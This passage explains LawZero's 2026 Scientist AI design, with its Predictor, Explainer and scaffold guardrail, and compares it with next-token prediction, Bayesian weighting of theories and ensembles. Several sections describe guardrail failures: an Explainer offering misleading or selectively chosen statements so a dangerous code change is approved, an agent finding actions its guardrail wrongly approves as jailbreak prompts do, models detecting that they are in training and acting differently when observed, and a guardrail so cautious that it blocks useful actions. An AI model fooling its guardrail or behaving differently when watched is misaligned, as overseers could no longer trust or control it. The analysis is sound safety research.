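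The example takes each source's reliability as given, whereas the Predictor would have to learn it. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models with the most weight will typically give a central role to facts about the world, not just to other statements. They reason that the world usually causes people's beliefs, and that one fact can explain many statements. If a compound has a certain property, that fact accounts for laboratory reports, textbooks and warnings in many languages. A theory without it would need a separate explanation for each.

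That expectation is reasonable, but the variable called "$x$ is true" may not actually mean that $x$ is true. The network might instead learn something like "reputable sources accept $x$". Bengio and colleagues reply that the same variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, logical consequences and measurements. A hidden meaning would make the theory longer, so the theory would have to explain the data better to compensate. This reply is strongest where measurements sometimes contradict reputable sources. In a field with no measurements, "reputable sources accept $x$" would also fit translations and paraphrases, and it might predict the records just as well.

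The design therefore needs a second assumption, that with enough contextualized data and computation the Predictor will understand well enough what statements mean. When a statement's meaning remains ambiguous, the Predictor's answer should reflect the ambiguity instead of settling on one reading. Bengio and colleagues say both assumptions need experimental testing. They propose comparing answers to "$x$ is true" and "somebody said $x$", rephrasing and translating questions, and testing the Predictor on factual questions in fields where its training data contained almost only communication acts.

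### Direct answers and averaged answers

The Predictor can answer a question in a single pass through its network. Bengio and colleagues call this "system 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, and warn that such answers may be incoherent. The slower "system 2" answer uses the Explainer, which samples a small set of latent statements that bear on the question. The Predictor samples a truth value for each statement, adds these values to the context and estimates the probability of $y$. The system does this several times and returns the average. The paper describes the procedure in words. As a formula, with $K$ repetitions, it is

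$$\hat{Q}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\left(y \mid x, z^{(k)}\right)$$

where $z^{(k)}$ stands for the statements in the $k$-th sample together with their truth values. The Explainer chooses the statements, but the truth values come from the Predictor. The Explainer can also arrange the statements in a chain or a network of dependencies, in which case the Predictor samples the first one and then each later one given those before it.

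Let $y$ be "the bridge is closed this morning" and $z$ be "the river flooded last night". The Predictor gives the flood a probability of 0.7. It gives the closure a probability of 0.9 if there was a flood and 0.2 if there wasn't. With many samples, the average approaches

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

Ten samples would typically miss this value by about 0.1, and a thousand by about 0.01.

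If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.4 rather than 0.69, its probabilities are inconsistent, because the rules of probability require the two answers to be equal. A training objective can penalize the gap, for instance by its square, which is about 0.08 here. The penalty also lets a latent statement help train the network, because it pushes the network to change the probability it gives the flood, even if nobody observed the flood.

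But the gap alone does not show which number is wrong. The network could close it by raising its direct answer to 0.69, or by keeping 0.4 and lowering the probability of a flood to about 0.29. Choosing between these changes requires data about floods and closures. The prior is perfectly consistent before the system has seen any data, so the objective has to reward agreement with the data as well as consistency.

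Averaging over latent statements would not change the exact posterior, because the law of total probability gives the same answer whichever statements one picks. Bengio and colleagues therefore call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". It helps because some questions are much harder for a real network than others. In their example, the network may be very uncertain whether a mathematical conjecture follows from the axioms, but able to judge each step of a proof sketch and become confident that way. The system can then show the user the sketch along with the answer.

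### Why the Explainer can be untrustworthy

An unconstrained Explainer could generate misleading or self-serving arguments. LawZero accepts this as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. The idea comes from the theory of proof systems, in which a powerful but untrusted prover supplies an argument and a limited but trustworthy verifier checks it. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but anyone who receives the factors can check them by multiplying, regardless of the sender's motives.

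In the same way, if the Explainer proposes a false statement, an accurate Predictor will give it a low probability, so the statement will have little effect on the average. LawZero cites several earlier uses of this division of labor in AI safety. In prover-estimator debate, for example, one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and another assigns probabilities to them.

The argument is weaker when the Explainer leaves something out. Imagine a guardrail that must decide whether a change to a program creates a security hole, and a Predictor whose direct answer is 0.05. The Explainer could propose one of two statements:

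| Proposed statement | Probability that it is true | Probability of a hole if true | Probability of a hole if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new code passes user input to the operating system unchecked | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| The program passes its existing tests | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

If the Explainer proposes only the statement about tests, the average matches the direct answer, so training has no inconsistency to penalize. The Predictor has honestly judged every statement it received, yet a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the change. The exact posterior would give the same answer in both rows, so the failure comes from the Predictor's limited computation, which the Explainer is meant to compensate for.

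The comparison with proofs fails here because a guardrail needs to be right both when a danger exists and when none does. A verifier can check an argument that a danger exists, but a list of harmless facts does not prove that there is none.

The design has some protection against omissions. When a source asserts a claim, the Explainer can't leave out the question of whether it is true, and the system can average over several sets of statements. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a chain of reasoning cannot be "plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free", because an argument that fails to support its conclusion makes the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalizes that. This should catch bad arguments, but training can only penalize inconsistencies among statements the Explainer proposed. The paper defines no separate training objective for finding the most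 damaging statements. It would help to reward the Explainer for statements that change the answer a lot, or to add a second Explainer that argues the opposite case, as in a debate.

A very capable Explainer might also learn which statements the Predictor misjudges. Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a similar danger, that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a language model's safety training. Part of his answer is the confidence interval proposed in 2025. It protects against errors the system can recognize, but a confident mistake would still get through.

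### What the accuracy argument proves

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if it approaches $P_n$, interprets statements as the user intends, and is cautious. A Predictor lacks caution when it gives a near-certain answer that the posterior does not support. For a given $\rho$, it fails on a query if its answer is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than $\rho$ away from that same value. With $\rho = 0.1$, answering 0.97 when the posterior is 0.85 is a failure. The Predictor is cautious if, for every $\rho$, the share of such failures among the queries it receives shrinks to zero as training continues.

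The paper proves this in a few lines. At $\rho = 0.1$, every failure involves an error of more than 0.05. If the share of queries with an error above some shrinking margin goes to zero, the share of failures also goes to zero once the margin is below 0.05. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives. It therefore gives a reader who doubts that training will converge no new reason to expect caution.

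The result also concerns shares of queries, not each individual query, so some rare queries may still get overconfident answers. This is a bigger problem with attackers, who would search for those queries, than with ordinary users. The paper does not address adversarial queries.

Another proposition covers deducible statements, those that unlimited computation would settle with certainty from the available information, such as a theorem that follows from known axioms. With two thresholds, the Predictor can sort statements into True, False and Unknown. According to the proposition, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's error rate on deducible statements approaches that of a posterior conditioned on unlimited data. The proof requires informative data and a training objective whose only minimum is at $P_n$. The result also depends on convergence, because training a neural network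 can stall before reaching that minimum.

Most interesting statements are not deducible. For example, whether a person intends to deceive may never be observed. However, the data and the prior fix the posterior probability exactly, so the statement "the posterior probability that the person intends to deceive is below 0.05" is deducible even though the intention is not. A guardrail can therefore base decisions on whether a probability is below a threshold if, as in the 2025 design, it leaves a margin for the network's error. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work, and without that measurement nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

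The overall conclusion, that Scientist AI is accurate, depends on both convergence and the assumption that the Predictor understands what statements mean. The paper calls this conclusion a "claim", its term for results that rest partly on informal reasoning. To support the assumption about meaning, the paper cites the language skills of existing models and argues that a Predictor would keep the information they use, since one could in principle recover next-token probabilities from the Predictor's answers. As in the 2025 design, even perfect convergence would not make up for too little data or a bad prior.

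### From an estimate to a released answer

Ordinary program code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, controls whether a user sees the Predictor's answer. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the estimate and returns "noprediction".

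The formal rule compares log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the risk without an answer were 5%, a rise to 30% would increase the log-odds by about 2.1. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would increase them slightly more, by about 2.3, although the risk would remain small. Such a guardrail therefore reacts to large relative increases in the risk of unlikely disasters, which a limit on the absolute risk might miss.

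Forecasts that influence events need another check. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the published forecast, because the forecast frightens depositors. Publishing 0.1 would raise the true chance to 0.18, and only a forecast of 0.5 would still be correct once published. The paper treats publication as an intervention in the causal model, which allows the scaffold to look for a self-consistent forecast. If there are several, or none, the scaffold must choose by explicit rules that people can audit.

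The Predictor must predict these effects, but its training must never reward it for causing them. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. If the property holds, dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training loss, and training does not greatly favour them, then a theorem in the paper bounds the probability that training produces one.

### Experiments so far

The nearest working precedent for the Explainer is *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2024), in which Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, trained a language model to sample chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The method treats this reasoning as a latent, or unobserved, variable and samples it according to how well it links the question to the answer.

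That work shows that researchers can train a language model to propose explanations in this probabilistic way, but it does not test the Predictor, the part of the 2026 design that judges them. A chain of thought gets its weight from a language model's probabilities for words, whereas Bengio and colleagues want the Explainer to produce separate statements, each with its own probability of being true.

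In late 2026, LawZero's *Research* listed only one experimental paper, which concerned existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activations while it processed one sentence, either by masking some of them, as developers sometimes do in training, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, located it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. Qwen3-32B could do so to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

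Because masking is a training technique, the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to notice that it is in training. If it could, developers would have more reason to worry about models that behave differently when observed, which is part of the case for an alternative. The experiment gives no evidence that a Predictor would be accurate or that an Explainer would find the right statements.

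The 2026 paper reports no experiments with either component. LawZero says it is evaluating each component at increasing scales, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. This test would not require training a large system from scratch.

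### What changed, and what remains a requirement

The two designs share the same target, a Bayesian posterior over explanations of the data, but differ in how they propose to reach it.

| | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Source of explanations | World model | Explainer |
| Weight of an explanation | How often the world model generates it | Probability from the Predictor |
| Source of answers | Inference machine | Predictor, directly or by averaging |
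| Training objective | GFlowNet objective for theories, simulated examples for answers | Any objective with its only minimum at $P_n$ |
| Human text | Evidence about hidden causes | Communication acts, each with "$x$ is true" as a latent statement if it asserts $x$ |
| Starting point | A language model at first, random weights later | Random weights, with language models for comparison |

LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), still compares the system to a scientist "reporting their best explanatory theories". The comparison fits the Explainer, which produces statements, better than the Predictor, which outputs a number. The definition of $P_n$ still depends on the theories, but the trained system may never write most of them down.

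The 2025 paper suggested a particular method for giving theories their correct weights, whereas the 2026 paper lists the properties that a training objective must have without choosing one. This makes the safety argument more general, but engineers still have to find an objective that has these properties and is practical for a large network.

Contextualization also has requirements but no algorithm, so somebody has to build an automated process that can contextualize a large part of the internet, including jokes, fiction and anonymous posts. A newspaper report that a minister denied a claim in a leaked memo involves at least three sources and two opposite assertions. If a language model does this work, its misreadings will enter the dataset as records that the Predictor must treat as true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also target the process.

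Accurately evaluating interventions is also an open problem, according to LawZero. The Predictor must learn what would happen if the system released an answer other than the one it would actually give.

Finally, the accuracy argument requires that the dataset, as it grows, will include everything that observation could reveal about which causal model is right. The 2025 proposal included a network that would suggest informative experiments for people to run. The 2026 paper requires informative data but gives no method for collecting it. LawZero adds that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system will average over both rather than seek an experiment to decide between them.

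## The case for next-token prediction

Next-token prediction already works at a large scale, but nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI at that scale. Defenders of language models can also argue from theory that the best possible predictor of text averages over weighted explanations, because any other method makes larger errors. If they are right, ordinary pretraining, in which a language model first learns from a huge collection of text, already provides much of what Scientist AI is meant to add.

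### Log loss and the posterior predictive over documents

Pretraining scores a network with log loss. For a document made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$, and $\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/100 costs about 6.6 bits. The total is the number of bits it takes to encode the document with the network's help.

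Log loss penalizes both overconfidence and vagueness. Suppose the next word is "rain" in 70% of similar contexts and "sun" in the rest. A network's average loss is 0.88 bits if it always assigns "rain" a probability of 0.7, 1.10 bits if it assigns 0.9, and 1 bit if it assigns 0.5.

The link to Bayes' rule appears when documents come from different sources. Suppose a network is trained on 2,000 weather diaries, half from a wet town where it rains on 90% of days and half from a dry town where it rains on 20%. The diaries don't name the town, and the weather on one day has no effect on the next. About 1,100 diaries start with a rainy day, and 850 of those also have rain on the second day. To minimize its loss, the network must therefore give rain a probability of 0.55 on the first day and 0.77 after one rainy entry.

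Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. One rainy day raises the probability of the wet town from 0.5 to 0.82, so the probability of rain the next day is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77. After three rainy days, the probability of the wet town is 0.99 and the probability of rain the next day is 0.89. The network was not given the information that there were two towns. It only had to match frequencies, as the inference machine in the 2025 design does with simulated cases.

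In general, if $\tau$ stands for the source of a document, the best predictor satisfies

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)$$

The optimal next-token prediction is a posterior predictive, with sources of text in place of theories. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) derives this from the fact that expected log loss is lowest when the network's distribution over whole sequences equals the true one, which is itself a mixture over sources. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds that no other predictor does as well on average. The network updates its posterior as it reads. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that this happens through changes in the network's internal activations, while its trained weights stay the same.

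Small networks come close to ideal Bayesian prediction. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved like exact Bayesian solutions, and the internal computations of the two were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) applies the same training to sequences generated by randomly chosen programs, which brings the method close to Solomonoff induction.

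These results leave three gaps between a real language model and a Scientist AI. The first is in their priors. In a language model, the weights in the formula start from how common each source is in the training data. If only 200 of the 2,000 diaries came from the wet town, its prior would be 0.1. Scientist AI's prior favours short theories instead, so a simple theory that few people have written about could start with a much higher weight than in a language model.

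The formula also describes the best predictor of new documents from the same sources. *Learning Universal Predictors* shows, however, that on a fixed collection, a network that can represent any distribution gets its lowest loss by matching the collection's frequencies exactly, which amounts to memorizing it. Language models generalize far better than a network that only memorized would, but the theorem doesn't explain why. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* points out that a given network may be unable to represent the best predictor, or may fail to reach it in training.

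### Why knowledge of the world lowers the loss

Real text comes from far more varied sources than two towns, including chemists writing up experiments, accountants adding columns of figures, and patients describing symptoms. What they write depends partly on the world, so a network can often predict their text better if it has some model of the world.

A laboratory report might name two chemicals and continue "when we mixed them, the solution turned". A network that has learned only grammar might give the next word "blue" a probability of 0.1, while one that has also learned some chemistry might give it 0.8. If "blue" is correct, knowing the chemistry reduces the loss on that word by three bits. Learning a rule that holds for a whole class of reactions reduces the loss on every report about them, including reports on combinations of chemicals that were never in the training data, where memorizing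 old reports would not help.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why they expect facts to be central to the leading causal models. But a network that predicts raw text would also benefit from representing a fact once and using it wherever it matters. If compression leads the Predictor to learn facts, it should also push a language model toward learning them.

The 2026 paper describes how to turn a Predictor into a language model. Given the beginning of a text, one can define the statement "this text continues in one of the ways that start with the word *wet*", and a similar statement for every other possible next token. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements are next-token probabilities. Bengio and colleagues have not tested whether this works with the same data and computation that a language model uses. The method also does not provide a way to use a language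 model to get the probability that a claim is true.

Good prediction also doesn't always require an explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes how researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the motion of planets. They then tested whether it had learned the law behind that motion. The article concludes that AI can predict such things without being able to say why they happen.

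This is a commentator's judgment on a narrow task, but such a gap could easily arise. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions predicts the next ones very well, so the law of gravity would save few additional bits. It would save more if the data also included comets, moons and spacecraft. An explanation lowers log loss only as far as it improves predictions on the training data, which may contain few cases where a shallow rule and a deep one make different predictions.

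### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

The best-known Bayesian account of language models dates from the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it would continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". OpenAI had not trained it to learn from examples, and ordinary documents rarely consist of such lists.

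Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the ability comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography typically moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer from the earlier text that it is reading a biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document a concept. Given a prompt, the best predictor averages over concepts:

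$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

If the examples in the prompt make one concept much more probable than the rest, that concept dominates the average and the model appears to have learned the task.

The difficulty is that a prompt differs from ordinary documents. In a real biography, "German" is unlikely to come directly before "Mahatma Gandhi". Each jump between examples is therefore improbable under every concept, and could by chance be less improbable under a wrong one. To study this, Xie and colleagues assumed that each concept generates text through a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token from each. They compared how fast evidence for the right concept builds up with how much the jumps can distort it.

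Suppose each example is 4 times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each jump favours the rival by a factor of at most 2. The odds for the right concept then at least double with every example, so ten examples multiply them by at least 1,024. If each example were only 1.5 times as probable under the right concept, the jumps could outweigh the evidence and the argument would fail. Longer examples help because each extra token can add evidence without adding a jump.

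The main theorem is that, if the evidence outweighs the distortion for every rival, the model's most probable answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The theorem does not guarantee that the model gives this answer the correct probability, which matters more for a system meant to output probabilities. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training documents perfectly.

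To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Accuracy stayed flat when the training documents came from a single concept, and the networks failed to learn from prompts when the training text had random transitions. At least in this artificial language, the networks needed coherent training documents of several kinds to learn from prompts.

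Some of the results fit the theory less well. With the smallest vocabulary, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on new documents, but their accuracies were 81% and 85%. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss reached 96%. Reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%, although order carries no information if the examples are treated as independent. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts outside the training mixture. An exact Bayesian would have a similar problem with any theory whose prior is zero.

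Later researchers removed some of the restrictive assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of this work, describes an analysis that splits the best predictor's error into one part from learning across many tasks and another from having seen only a little of the current task. However, the concepts in this theory identify only the kind of document. In the biographies example, inferring the concept lets a model predict that a nationality comes next, but the model must still have learned elsewhere that Marie Curie was Polish.

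### What the systems of 2026 add to the case

The practical argument for next-token prediction is that the strongest general-purpose AI systems of 2026 in mathematics and science are language models, whose training began with predicting text. Bengio (2025) himself listed notable advances by current systems in abstract reasoning, mathematics, computer science and science in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, his slides for an October 2025 talk. This record is evidence against the claim that predicting text cannot lead to scientific ability.

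Text prediction doesn't account for all of these systems' abilities, however, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, for example, a model can write many solutions to a problem while a program checks the final answers, and training then makes the successful solutions more likely. Pretraining still matters a great deal, because the model has to solve a problem at least occasionally, even if only once in a thousand attempts, before there is a success to reinforce.

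Still, the checker gives direct information on whether an answer is right, which the next word of a document does not. The record is therefore good evidence that text pretraining is an excellent starting point, but weaker evidence that predicting text is enough by itself, especially in fields where no program can check the answers.

Reinforcement learning also brings back the problem that Scientist AI was designed to avoid. When people rate the answers, training rewards a model for its effect on the raters, and Bengio and colleagues think this amplifies any human-like drives the model has picked up from text. A model still learns to produce whatever earns a reward when a program checks its proofs instead, even though the program has no preferences to appeal to.

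### A sentence being written and a claim being true

Bengio and colleagues can accept the mathematics of log loss and still reject the conclusion. They reply that a language model and a Predictor assign probabilities to different events, which Bengio's slides describe as "someone wrote X" and "X is true". Even a perfect estimate of the probability that someone wrote X may be a bad estimate of the probability that X is true, and a lower log loss doesn't necessarily bring the two probabilities closer together.

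A language model's most probable next sentence may not express the most probable meaning, because some meanings can be worded in more ways than others. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the next sentence meaning that a bridge is unsafe, and 0.4 to it meaning that the bridge is safe. The warning has three equally common wordings, "the bridge is unsafe", "the bridge could collapse" and "nobody should cross the bridge", so each gets 0.2. If people nearly always write the reassurance as "the bridge is safe", that sentence gets almost 0.4. It is then the most probable sentence, even though the next sentence is more likely to be a warning.

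One could fix this by adding up the probabilities of all sentences with the same meaning. There are a great many such sentences, but a model could estimate the total by sampling many continuations and grouping them by meaning. The total would still be the probability that somebody writes a warning. This can differ from the probability that the bridge is unsafe, because people sometimes write warnings about safe bridges.

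### Ninety documents about one question

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Claim A is that a certain compound dissolves in water, and claim B is that it does not. The two are equally probable before we read anything. Of the 90 documents on the question, 85 state A, but all of them copy a single source that is right 60% of the time. The other 5 state B, and each reports an independent measurement that is right 70% of the time.

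A language model trained only on these documents, with no hint about what kind of document comes next, should continue with A in 85 of 90 cases, or about 94%. This is the right prediction for its training task, because a 91st document from the same mixture of copies and measurements will probably contain A.

To find the probability that A is true, we need to know how probable the evidence is under each claim. The copies add no evidence, so the 85 documents count as one report.

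| | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| The copied source says A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All five measurements say B | 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 | 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168 |
| Both | 0.0015 | 0.067 |

With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.067), or about 2%.

New documents also affect the two numbers differently. Another 900 copies would raise the default continuation from 94% to 99.5% but leave the posterior at 2%. Five more measurements in favour of B would lower the default continuation only to 89% but the posterior to about 0.03%. More text of the same kind therefore doesn't make the default continuation a better guide to the truth.

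The Bayesian calculation would be harder in practice than in the example, which states who copied whom and how reliable everyone is. A system that treated the 85 copies as independent reports, each right 60% of the time, would calculate odds of about 13 trillion to 1 in favour of A. If the five measurements all came from one instrument and were right or wrong together, they would count as one, and A's probability would be 39%. Bengio and colleagues expect the source details in contextualized records to help the system estimate reliability. But copied texts don't always include their source, so the Predictor would often have to infer the copying from similar phrases and dates. The example proves that 94% is the answer to a different question from the one a scientist would ask, but it doesn't show whether a trained Predictor would arrive at 2%.

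### What a good text model could answer

Defenders of language models can make the strong reply that nobody has to use the default continuation. A user can ask the model to complete a text that begins "Five laboratories measured the solubility of the compound independently, and a careful review of their results found that". By Xie and colleagues' argument, this prompt makes the model give more weight to a different kind of document. Careful reviews depend on measurements more than popular articles do, and a model that predicts both kinds well should have learned this, so it might answer B.

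The answer would still be the probability of a sentence, but it could come close to the probability of the claim. If a report is right with a probability of $r$, whichever claim is true, then

$$P(\text{the report says B}) = r\,P(\text{B}) + (1-r)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{B})\bigr)$$

In the example, B has a probability of about 0.98. An ideal text model that predicts one more measurement with $r = 0.7$ should give the result B a probability of only 0.69, because the measurement itself may be wrong. If it predicts the conclusion of a review that is right 99% of the time, the probability is 0.97. The more reliable the imagined document is, the closer the predicted probability gets to the posterior for the claim.

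This works only if the model treats the prompt as a sign of reliability. A prompt is more text, and in real documents the words "careful measurement shows" may come from a laboratory or an advertisement. A model trained on both should take the advertisements into account, so its answer will again be a mixture. Small changes in wording may also change the answer. If three reasonable prompts give B probabilities of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, log loss gives no reason to treat any of them as the probability that B is true. In the 2026 design, by contrast, a query about B has only one correct value.

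The two approaches also differ in how they handle claims that no reliable document has discussed. A language model must infer what a careful reviewer would write about such a claim from its knowledge of other reviews. Bengio expects the Predictor's latent variables to provide more training signal for these claims. But the language model has seen the same sources, so the disagreement is mostly about which kind of training teaches a network to combine them correctly, and how a user can extract the result.

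An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could build an artificial world in which they know every fact, and generate documents about it with known patterns of copying and measurement. They could then train three networks of the same size with the same amount of computation. The first would predict the next token of the raw text, the second would learn the Predictor's objective from contextualized records, and the third would predict the next token of those records. The third is needed because any advantage the Predictor has over the first network could come entirely from better labels on the data.

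The test questions should cover topics where the popular claim is false and the training data contain no careful review. Researchers would have to use other topics to choose the language models' prompts, since anyone who knows the answer can find a prompt that produces it. They could then add copies of a claim, which should not change the answers, and independent measurements, which should change them by the amount Bayes' rule requires. If the prompted model trained on raw text did as well on these tests as the Predictor, accuracy would be little reason to build a Predictor. If only the networks trained on contextualized records passed, the labels would explain their success. If only the Predictor passed, that would be evidence that training on the truth of claims adds something that predicting text does not.

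## The case that weighing theories adds little

Someone can accept that predicting text is not enough and still doubt that a better system needs Bayes' rule. In the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes a framework for robust AI systems, a sceptic welcomed attempts to find readable hypotheses that predict well on hard tasks, but wrote that the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan "doesn't add much value". A defender replied that ordinary machine learning keeps only one hypothesis at a time, so it has no good way to detect that a new situation differs from its training data. A Bayesian system would still hold other hypotheses, and disagreement among them could serve as a warning.

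The sceptic argued that developers could get each supposed benefit more easily in other ways. They could replace the prior with a matching penalty in ordinary training, and they could consider alternative theories by training several networks and comparing the answers. The sceptic added that a Bayesian system isn't guaranteed to predict well in new situations either, because its predictions there depend on its prior.

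### A penalty in place of a prior

A regularizer is a penalty that makes some solutions more costly during training. Let $\theta$ stand for a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To imitate a prior, training can minimize

$$-\log P(D \mid \theta) - \log P(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss and the second is the penalty. If the prior for each parameter is a bell curve around zero, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. Developers have used this penalty, known as weight decay, for decades, so in this sense ordinary networks already have a prior.

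However, this training looks for the single best solution. In the earlier example, it would keep theory B and discard theory A, although A had a third of the weight. A different penalty could favor A, but the training would then discard B. It is also hard to write a penalty that matches Scientist AI's prior. That prior depends on the length of a written theory, and no simple formula gives the length of the theory that a network's parameters represent.

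Another kind of regularizer does keep both theories. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that some ordinary objectives with an added entropy term also push a learner to cover all plausible hypotheses. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If $q(T)$ is the probability that the learner gives to theory $T$, the objective to maximize is

$$\sum_T q(T)\log\left[P(D \mid T)\,P(T)\right] - \sum_T q(T)\log q(T)$$

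Without the second sum, the best choice is to put all the probability on B, because B scores 0.32 and A scores 0.16. With the second sum, the best choice is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The objective is then −0.73 in natural logarithms, compared with −1.14 for B alone. For any list of theories, the Bayesian posterior maximizes the objective.

The sceptic is therefore right that a regularizer can be enough, but this one acts on a distribution over explicit theories rather than on the parameters of one network. Training such a distribution amounts to Bayesian inference. The remaining dispute is about where the benefit comes from. The sceptic held that the only difficulty is building predictors that people can interpret, and that an ordinary ensemble of them would then provide most of the benefit.

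### How many networks an ensemble needs

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. It averages their predictions, and disagreement among them signals uncertainty. Sceptics argue that training networks this way is already a good approximation to drawing them from a posterior. If so, a Bayesian method would only repeat what an ensemble does.

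Bengio and colleagues object that several explanations often fit the data equally well, and the usual training objectives don't reward a learner for spreading its belief over them. The defender in the forum discussion gave some familiar examples in which the wrong rule worked throughout training: a network meant to recognize types of tank learned to tell day from night, and an agent meant to collect coins learned to move right.

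An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the rules "shows a tank" and "taken in daylight" explain the labels on a set of photographs equally well, but the daylight rule is easier to learn, so each independent training run has a 90% chance of learning it. The chance that all five members of an ensemble learn it is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they do, they will agree that a night photograph of a tank shows no tank. The number of members that learn a rule depends on how easily training finds it, which may differ from how well the evidence supports it.

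Small ensembles also usually miss unlikely explanations. Suppose that a theory with a weight of 1% predicts that an action will cause a disaster, and all other theories predict that it won't. The posterior predictive probability of disaster is then 1%. Even if every network were a perfect draw from the posterior, 95% of five-member ensembles would include no network with the disaster theory and would put the risk at zero. The others would put it at 20% or more. An ensemble would need 299 networks to have a 95% chance of including the disaster theory. An inference machine that learns from thousands of simulated cases could estimate the 1% without the need to train hundreds of large networks.

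The defender also suggested that an ensemble might have to be extremely large to match a Bayesian learner that used fewer resources, but conceded that this was speculation without a concrete algorithm. Sceptics ask why Bayesian methods are not already common if they beat ensembles. The usual answer is that they take too much computation. One participant recalled that, in 2021, the best ways to estimate uncertainty in one area of safety research were to ask a capable language model directly or to average about four good models. Both seemed to do better than a Bayesian regression on features that a network had learned. No published figures support this recollection, but it fits the sceptics' view that the quality of the models matters more than how they are combined.

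Keeping more alternatives can also make a guardrail too cautious. The hypothesis that an action is harmful whenever people cannot understand it is short and may fit most past judgments of harm, so its weight need not be tiny. If its weight is 6%, every action people cannot understand has at least a 6% risk of harm. A guardrail with a 5% threshold will then block all of them, including most of what would make an advanced AI useful. The defender pointed out that we can be unsure of every detailed model and still be confident about a part they share, just as we can be sure that a building has a door without knowing its floor plan. This helps when the plausible theories agree, but here they disagree about harm itself, so someone has to find evidence against the cautious hypothesis or accept a higher threshold.

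*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* proposes cautious rules for rejecting an agent's actions and proves limits on the probability of harm. It assumes an oracle that can infer the posterior over hypotheses. The forum post that introduces the work concedes that obtaining such an oracle is probably the hard part, so the proofs don't help decide whether a real Bayesian system would do better than an ensemble.

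### What experiments on neural networks measure

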